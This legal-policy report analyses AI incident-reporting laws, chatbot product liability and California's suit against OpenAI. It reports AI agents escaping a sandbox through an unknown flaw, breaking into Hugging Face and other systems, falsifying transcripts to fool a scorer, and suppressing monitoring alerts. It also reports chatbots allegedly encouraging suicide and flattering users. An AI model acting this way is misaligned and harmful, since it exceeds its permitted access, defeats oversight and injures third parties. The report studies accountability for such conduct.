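SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US law of its kind. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
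- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to build a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.

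These thresholds leave out a lot of serious harm. In the invented hospital case, the developer would not have to report the stroke patient's injury, because nobody stole or altered the weights, the model did what its user asked, and only one patient was injured, far fewer than 50. The 24-hour rule would not require a report either, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Deception is the only kind of incident on the list that a developer might have to report before anyone is harmed.

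Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page repeats this requirement. The summaries might alert officials to dangerous testing, but they cover a company's own risk assessments and would not necessarily reveal an incident.

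New York copied California's definition and shortened the deadline to 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, that period starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't put off the report until it has finished investigating. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that telling the police within 24 hours does not excuse a developer from reporting to the state's new AI office. That office can write rules requiring more information after an incident.

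Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Lawyers may disagree about when its reporting duty starts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the duties that begin in 2028. But in the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 2028 date applies to safety frameworks and audits, and the section on incident reports has no date of its own. The reporting duty therefore seems to start on 1 January 2027, which is also the safer date for a developer to assume.

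The penalties are small for companies of this size. O'Melveny, another law firm, puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation, and only large developers can be fined. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company California can fine. New York and Illinois also fine only large developers for failing to report, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty.

### The EU AI Act

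The EU has separate duties for AI systems and for the models they are built on. Article 73 of the AI Act covers systems the act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Its definition of a serious incident is much broader than California's, and includes serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment, as well as breaches of the law protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report once it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, however, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, and so the duty to report incidents involving them, to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

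Article 55 already binds developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, does. Signatories must send a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The five-day category matters most for AI agents because it includes cyberattacks, even if no one is injured.

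### Cybersecurity and privacy laws

Cybersecurity laws mostly require the victim of an attack to report it. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will cover companies in sectors such as energy and information technology once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA's) final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for finalizing it, and then set a target of May 2026. To encourage candor, Congress barred regulators from basing enforcement on information they learned solely from a CIRCIA report.

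The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a listed company to disclose an incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and the company must not drag out that decision. The US Attorney General can delay the filing by 30 days, and then extend the delay, if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied the call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. It told investors in July, after the Justice Department approved two delays. Treating an incident as a security threat can therefore delay the only report that the public would otherwise see.

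The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, including software, to report severe security incidents and any flaw that a "malicious actor" has exploited without the system owner's permission. That wording is hard to apply to AI agents. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to get online, but OpenAI apparently meant no harm, and it owned the system they escaped from. A manufacturer would be unwise to withhold a report on these grounds, because the flaw is equally dangerous whoever found it. Online services without a product mostly come under a separate directive, NIS2, which has similar 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines.

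Privacy laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a breach law in every US state, apply when an intruder reaches personal data. California gives companies 30 days to notify affected residents. Of the duties in this section, only these are designed mainly to warn the people whose data an intruder has taken. None of them requires a company whose AI agent broke into another company's systems to tell that other company.

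### Dangerous products, abuse images and crimes

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, manufacturers, distributors and retailers must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product is hazardous. A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for up to ten working days. The act covers consumer products, which it defines as "articles". Faulty software can make an article such as a thermostat or an electric bicycle defective. A chatbot on its own is probably not an article, so a developer whose chatbot injures a user probably has no duty to tell the commission.

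Online providers must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports to police. The law does not require providers to search for such material. Computer-generated images count if they show sexually explicit conduct and either are indistinguishable from images of a real child or alter a picture of an identifiable one. The sexual deepfakes that people made with Grok could therefore trigger a report if they showed children, but not if they showed only adults. Some "undressing" images of children may not meet the definition.

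Most people and companies have no general duty to report a crime. The federal offence of misprision of felony punishes someone who knows of a felony and conceals it, but courts require an active step beyond silence. After hackers stole the data of millions of Uber users in 2016, Joseph Sullivan, then the company's security chief, took such a step by disguising a payment to the hackers as a reward for finding bugs. A jury convicted him in 2022 of misprision and of obstructing an FTC investigation. Ohio is an exception among the states because knowingly failing to report a felony can be an offence there.

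The lack of a duty to report matters most when a company sees signs that a user may commit a crime. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier over violent content but had not told the police because it judged that the conversations did not show an imminent threat.

### Testing the dates of the Hugging Face break-in

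Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July 2026 and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's staff connected the break-in to their own test on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The table uses these dates to work out the deadline under each duty. For duties that did not apply, it shows what the deadline would have been.

| Duty | Who would report | Clock starts | Deadline | Result | Reason |
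|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: injury or catastrophe | OpenAI | 20 July | 4 August | Not triggered | No known injury, and no reported damage near $1 billion |
| SB 53: deception | OpenAI | On discovering the deception | 15 days later | Disputed | Agents falsified records, but the link to catastrophic risk is arguable |
| RAISE Act and Illinois act | OpenAI | 20 July | 23 July | Not triggered | Neither had taken effect |
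| EU AI Act, Article 73 | OpenAI | 20 July | 4 August | Not triggered | No high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 and code | OpenAI | 20 July | 25 July | Disputed | Most agents ran on a model that was never on the market |
| CIRCIA | Hugging Face, perhaps OpenAI | 13 July | 16 July | Not triggered | The duty depends on a final rule taking effect |
| SEC rule | Either company | 20 July for OpenAI | 24 July | Not triggered | Neither company had listed shares |
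| GDPR | Hugging Face | 13 July at the latest | 16 July | Disputed | Depends on whether the agents put personal data at risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Maker of the exploited software | On learning of the exploit | 24 hours later | Not triggered | Reporting began two months later |
| Consumer Product Safety Act | OpenAI | None | None | Not triggered | No consumer product and no known injury |
| Child sexual abuse material | Either company | None | None | Not triggered | No such material |
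| Reporting a crime | Either company | None | None | Not triggered | No general duty, and both companies disclosed the break-in |

The incident did not clearly trigger any of these duties. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI seems to have done this by choice.

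The EU entry depends on which model is considered. The AI Act excludes research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, which probably excludes the internal research model behind most of the agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI could argue that it was testing Sol without the safeguards that customers get, so the version that attacked Hugging Face was not the one on the market. The code's reference to cyberattacks is a good argument against any claim that the harm was too small to report. In any case, the European Commission could not impose fines under Article 55 until 2 August.

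Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's law, SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He was plainly right about the thresholds for injury and catastrophe. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which is the kind of conduct SB 53 describes, but the damage was far too small to meet those thresholds.

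Deception is harder to dismiss, because it requires no injury. The law excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. It does not obviously become a test of deception just because the agents began to deceive.

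Outside investigators reported on 26 August that agents had falsified some transcripts. This was sixteen days after Snow spoke, so lawmakers at the hearing did not have the best public evidence of deception. OpenAI would still have two reasonable defences. The first is that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer that was apparently never switched on, which may not count as subverting a developer's monitoring. The second, probably stronger, is that the falsification seems to have consisted of small trials, which may not demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if the hacking does. The agency does not seem to have changed its position, since a spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover all cyber incidents at AI companies.

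Reporting deadlines are more useful for prevention when they apply to earlier near misses. By the time OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the attack was over, and OpenAI went public within a day. No deadline in the table would have produced a faster warning. But OpenAI had learned on 4 July that agents in the same test had taken control of an internal server. If the law had covered that near miss, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed testing and the day before agents got online again. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. Only the 72-hour deadline would have given a state office a chance to intervene in time, though it is far from certain that the office would have understood the report and acted within a day.

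### Paul Ohm's testimony

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that AI agents are "exposing gaps in the legal frameworks" that protect people and infrastructure from cyberattacks, as LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The table supports his claim well when it comes to incident reporting. The cybersecurity reporting duties would mostly have fallen on Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI eventually found out, but its AI reporting duties would have applied only if the incident had involved injuries, enormous losses or a contestable kind of deception.

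The table also qualifies the claim by showing that some of the gaps come from timing. If the same attack had happened in 2027, New York would have required a report within 72 hours if the deception counted, and the maker of the exploited software would have had to decide whether an AI agent is a malicious actor. The gap created by the high threshold for harm would have remained, because New York and Illinois copied that threshold.

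Ohm's reported proposals dealt mainly with liability. He suggested letting people sue under the federal hacking law, and imposing strict liability when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to keep quiet about them if it has no duty to report them.

At the same hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, asked Congress to mandate disclosure of incident logs to third parties. Senator Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked witnesses about options for incident reporting, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said voluntary reports from AI companies were insufficient and argued for mandatory ones.

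In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

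### Confidential reports or public ones

California, New York and Illinois all keep incident reports confidential and exempt them from public-records requests. Confidentiality is useful because a report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed, and publishing it would help attackers. Companies also write more freely when they don't expect their reports to be used against them in a lawsuit. Aviation is the usual precedent. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of errors from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for inadvertent violations that they report within ten days. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, partly because a lab that found a dangerous flaw might otherwise quietly patch it before release.

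The events of summer 2026 are the best argument for publication. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed. A confidential report to California officials would have prompted that search only if the officials had passed on a warning. SB 53 lets them send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't require them to warn other developers or the victims.

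Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the law works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If no developer has filed a report, there may have been no qualifying incidents, or companies may be reading the definition narrowly. The annual report may not settle this, because there are so few frontier developers that an anonymised account detailed enough to be useful to the others would probably identify the company.

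Voluntary publication puts companies that disclose incidents at a disadvantage. When KQED wrote about the break-in, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Customers may well have concluded that their competitors' models were better behaved, though silence didn't show this. A duty to publish would remove the advantage of staying silent if it applied to every company and somebody checked that they complied.

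The two approaches can be combined by giving the government an early confidential report and the public a later account, once the developer has fixed the flaws. Similarly, US air-crash investigators usually publish a preliminary report within about a month and a fuller one much later. Federal law keeps their conclusions about the cause out of civil damages suits. Such a rule for AI could make developers less afraid to publish, but victims would have to prove the cause again with evidence that the developer holds.

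## Pursuing a harm as a product defect or an unfair business practice

An injured person can sue without waiting for an incident report or a regulator. The US cases that have tested product liability claims against AI companies mostly concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, delusions or violence.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

US judges have long been reluctant to treat words as products. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable for the book's contents. The judges contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also count as a product. A chatbot resembles both the book and the charts, because it is software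 but does its harm through words.

The best-known ruling on the question is Garcia v. Character Technologies. Character.AI is an app on which people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of such chats, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app is a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

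The distinction works well for age checks. It works less well for mannerisms, since a chatbot's mannerisms consist of the words it produces.

Conway also let the claims against Google continue. Garcia alleged that the underlying model came from Google and needed Google's cloud services to run. If so, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component. Other companies that supply models to developers could therefore face similar claims.

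At that stage of a case, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury or an appeals court could consider either point. Other judges are free to disagree with her. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may offer plaintiffs "false hope", though he also thought such suits might end the AI industry.

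Judges have split in a similar way over social media. In 2023 a California state judge rejected product liability claims against several platforms but allowed negligence claims, while a federal judge in the same state accepted product claims about particular functions. In the state litigation, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. Plaintiffs suing chatbot companies usually plead negligence as well, because they can prove it by showing carelessness, without having to show that the chatbot is a product. Congress could remove the uncertainty by passing the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products.

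### Choosing a theory and a test

The plaintiff can challenge the design, the warnings or both. A failure-to-warn claim requires that the company knew or could have known of the danger, and that an adequate warning would likely have prevented the injury. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known how dangerous it was. The defendants objected that she had not described any habit of reading warnings or supervising his use of technology, but Conway held that she did not have to. Warnings can help users and parents, but they would not have helped the stroke patient in the hypothetical hospital case, who never saw the chatbot.

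One of the two main tests courts use to judge a product's design is the consumer-expectation test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, rely on this test in their case against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). It lets them avoid arguing about engineering. But in Soule v. General Motors (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases in which jurors can judge a product's safety from everyday experience. Jurors probably don't need an expert to tell them that a chatbot should not encourage a suicidal teenager, but few of them know how well a chatbot should resist a jailbreak.

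Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh the risks of the design against its benefits and compare it with feasible alternatives. In many states, the injured person must prove that the risks outweigh the benefits. Since Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), California has instead required the manufacturer to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury. This rule matters for AI because most of the suits over GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI retired in February 2026, are now before California's state courts as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026).

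### A worked example of the risk-utility test

The usual starting point is a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). A person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For a safeguard that only lowers the probability, the comparison is:

cost of the safeguard < (probability without it − probability with it) × loss

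In the hospital case, a subscriber got hacking help by claiming to be a security tester. The patient's lawyer proposes that the chatbot should require proof of authorisation before giving such help. Suppose this check would cost the developer and its honest customers $4 million a year, including the delays to legitimate testers. Suppose also that it would cut the yearly chance of someone exploiting the loophole to carry out a serious attack from 15 per cent to 3 per cent, and that such an attack would do $60 million of harm. The check would then prevent an expected (0.15 − 0.03) × $60 million = $7.2 million of harm a year, which is more than it costs, so the lawyer wins.

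These numbers are invented, and in a real case experts would dispute every one of them. The table changes one estimate at a time and holds the others constant.

| Estimate that changes | Range | Expected harm avoided per year | Cost per year | Is the check worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check | $3 million to $6 million | $7.2 million | $3 million to $6 million | Yes, at any value |
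| Loss from an attack | $40 million to $90 million | $4.8 million to $10.8 million | $4 million | Yes, at any value |
| Reduction in probability | 1 to 15 percentage points | $0.6 million to $9 million | $4 million | Only above 6.7 points |

The reduction in probability decides the result because it is by far the least certain estimate. Accountants can estimate staff costs, and hospitals know roughly what an outage costs, but serious attacks through one loophole are too rare for reliable statistics. The developer can also argue that a determined attacker would have switched to another chatbot, in which case even a perfect check would prevent very little. The best evidence is in the developer's logs, which record how often people claimed to be testers and what they did next. Under California's rule, the developer would bear the burden of proof on this point.

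The figures must cover the same period and the same users. If the chatbot handles 200 million conversations a year, a 15 per cent annual chance of an attack means about one attack in 1.3 billion conversations. Jurors may consider that risk negligible, but the $4 million spread over the same 200 million conversations is also only two cents each.

An earlier version of the same product can show that a safer design was feasible. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*, a lawsuit over a young man's fatal overdose alleges that earlier versions of ChatGPT sometimes refused questions about drug use, whereas GPT-4o gave him more direct guidance. OpenAI could answer that the earlier versions also refused people who needed the information to stay safe. Jurors would then have to decide how much those refusals count against the safeguard.

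Companies have a reason not to write such calculations down. In Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company (1981), lawyers for a boy burned in a Ford Pinto showed jurors that the company had priced safer fuel-tank designs and declined to use them. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. But a developer that never estimates the risk will have little evidence to offer in California when it must prove that its design's benefits outweighed its risks.

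### Causation and the cases against OpenAI

OpenAI's main defence in the Raine case is that ChatGPT did not cause the teenager's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The earlier suicidal thoughts are serious evidence, but California law requires only that a defect be a substantial factor in the harm, not the sole cause. The referrals suggest that OpenAI had built in a safeguard and that it worked, but the family can reply that the system detected the danger each time and still continued the conversation.

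According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to cut himself off from other people, that this made him dependent on it and severely depressed, and that ChatGPT romanticised suicide during a four-hour conversation before his death. OpenAI could dispute each step in this causal argument, though the chat logs may document the steps unusually well.

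Causation is even harder to prove when a user kills someone else. A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Her claim depends heavily on what the gunman typed. British Columbia's suit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting avoids some of this difficulty. The Straits Times reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of failing to report violent activity by the shooter, so the dispute is about what the company did with information it had.

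Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others were at fault.

The reported 2026 rulings in the cases against OpenAI have mostly been procedural. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate its users, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI wanted the federal court to defer to a related state case brought by First County Bank, the executor of the mother's estate,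 according to Courthouse News. Seeborg decided only that the two cases could run in parallel and did not rule on whether ChatGPT is defective.

New cases are arriving faster than courts are ruling on the main issues. On 16 October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that by mid-November at least eight states were also suing over harm ChatGPT had allegedly done to children and adults.

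### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people who sue over a defamatory post generally have to sue its author, not the platform. An AI company can argue that Section 230 also covers a chatbot's answers, because they derive from users' prompts and from other people's writing in the training data. This argument is fairly good when the chatbot quotes a web page but much weaker when it composes something new, because the statute does not protect a company that helped create the content. At the oral argument in Gonzalez v. Google (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the protection would not extend to AI that generates its own content, though a remark from the bench has no legal force.

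Plaintiffs also reply that their complaint is about design. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), the parents of boys who died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim because it concerned Snap's design, not anyone's post.

Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment instead. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, it told Conway that courts had consistently dismissed claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech blamed for a minor's suicide or homicide. It also argued that a court order changing the chatbot would violate users' right to receive speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video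 games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why words that a language model strings together express anything.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, objects that the judge's analysis was cursory. The objection has some force, because people can have a right to read something whether or not its source has anything to express. But the company could still lose even if the output is speech. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher had accepted for the purposes of the case that it meant to help murderers. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the widow in the Florida State case likewise argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI.

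The free-speech defence is probably strongest against a claim that would stop a chatbot from discussing a subject with adults, and weakest against one that would require an age check or a way to report problems. Focusing on design therefore helps plaintiffs both by making the app look more like a product and by making the claim look less like censorship.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

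EU Directive 2024/2853 settles several points that US judges are still deciding case by case. It defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. Its preamble excludes information as such, such as the content of an e-book, so European judges may still have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful answer is a malfunction or merely bad information.

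A claimant first presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A judge can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. The judge must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
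- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use.

Another presumption, especially relevant to AI, applies when proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because the technology is so complex. If the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the judge must presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence.

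The hospital patient would do considerably better under these rules than in most US courts. The patient could ask to see the safeguard's test results and would benefit if the developer refused. The subscriber's crime would not reduce what the developer owed the patient for a defect. The hospital could not claim, because only natural persons can. Families in cases like Raine could seek compensation for a death. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which might include a delusion that required treatment.

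The benefits will arrive gradually. Products already on the market by 9 December 2026 remain under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification, including one made through an update, can bring a product under the new rules. Lawyers will probably argue over which model updates qualify. The presumption based on broken safety rules will also be less useful at first, because the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems have been delayed.

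### California's case against OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face fitted product law poorly, so California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied instead on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, neither of which requires a sale. Bonta announced an investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

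The first of the claim's two main parts is that OpenAI endangered the public. The California Attorney General alleges that the company removed safeguards during testing, breached its internal policies and continued despite evidence that its precautions could not contain the models. The state says that OpenAI's agents also attacked code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and it relies on OpenAI's admission that it lost control more than 80 times in testing. According to Boone, the state adds that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

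California also alleges deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it conducted such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and the state says this was misleading. OpenAI may reply that nobody subscribes to ChatGPT because of how the company tests unreleased models. But the state has a useful precedent in Kasky v. Nike (2002), where California's Supreme Court held that Nike's statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech. Consumer-protection law can reach misleading commercial speech, so it can apply to statements about how a company makes its products even when the products themselves are fine.

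In its nuisance claim, California argues that a future loss of control could threaten any service that depends on a computer or an internet connection, such as the power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions named in the complaint, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. California's courts have been more receptive to such claims than Oklahoma's. In People v. ConAgra (2017), a state appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it while knowing the danger. OpenAI also cannot easily argue that the state is attacking the sale of a lawful product, since the suit concerns OpenAI's own testing. But it can argue that the hazard is speculative, or that it has already fixed the weaknesses. The 80 incidents matter most here because they make it harder to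 dismiss the break-in as a single accident, though how much they help the state depends on how serious the other incidents were.

California says OpenAI has made this impossible to judge by withholding "the full universe of incidents", a phrase from the complaint quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The suit came seven weeks after the September subpoena, which is not very long for a large and sensitive request. But OpenAI had already given outside investigators unredacted transcripts in August, so at least some of the evidence was ready.

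The state wants a court to order OpenAI to end the hazard and change its practices. It also seeks civil penalties, and Boone reports that it wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the risky conduct. Those profits may be hard to identify because the main model was never on sale. The complaint's title refers to penalties, which go to public funds and not to Hugging Face, although Barmann describes the suit as seeking monetary damages.

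OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general. These steps are relevant mainly to whether a court needs to order further changes, and they do not rebut the claim that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading.

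### What counts as one violation

A court can impose up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, so California judges decide in each case. The table shows the maximum total penalty under several ways of counting. The last row assumes, for illustration, that a million Californians saw a misleading assurance about safety.

| One violation is | Number | Maximum penalty |
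|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face as a whole | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each loss of control in testing | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | About 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each action in Hugging Face's record of the intrusion | About 17,000 | $42.5 million |
| Each Californian who saw a misleading assurance | 1 million (invented) | $2.5 billion |

Only the last result would be more than trivial for OpenAI, so the state has a strong financial reason to emphasise deception, even though the break-in attracted most of the attention. California's courts have accepted large numbers of violations before. In a case over pelvic mesh implants, a judge found about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing and imposed $1,250 for each, or $344 million. An appeals court reduced the total to $302 million in 2022 because the state had not proved what sales staff said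 in some of their conversations with doctors.

California would similarly have to prove what OpenAI told people and how many people its statements reached. A judge must also consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, as well as the company's wealth. The constitution also forbids excessive fines, so the total could be far below the maximum.

### Where product and consumer law fall short

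Unreleased models are mostly outside product law. Strict liability in the United States generally applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product, and the EU directive exempts a manufacturer that never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A developer could therefore face stricter rules for a cautious public release than for a dangerous internal test. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* blurs this distinction by describing OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July, which would make a product claim easier if it were true. According to City & State PA (2026), the coalition's letter to OpenAI referred more carefully to possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes.

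Injury suits also work poorly for diffuse harm, because they require an injured person. On 12 November four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law, seeking only an injunction. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites actual incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to Philadelphia's police, and the risk of future catastrophes that could kill everyone. Because the groups sued five companies, they avoid OpenAI's objection that California singled it out.

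Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs have had to show since 2004 that the unfair practice cost them money or property. California's Supreme Court eased this requirement in 2023, when it let a medical association sue Aetna because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy. The four groups may be able to make a similar argument about their work on AI. But when everybody shares a risk, no particular plaintiff has a loss to claim, which is one reason these cases depend so much on public officials.

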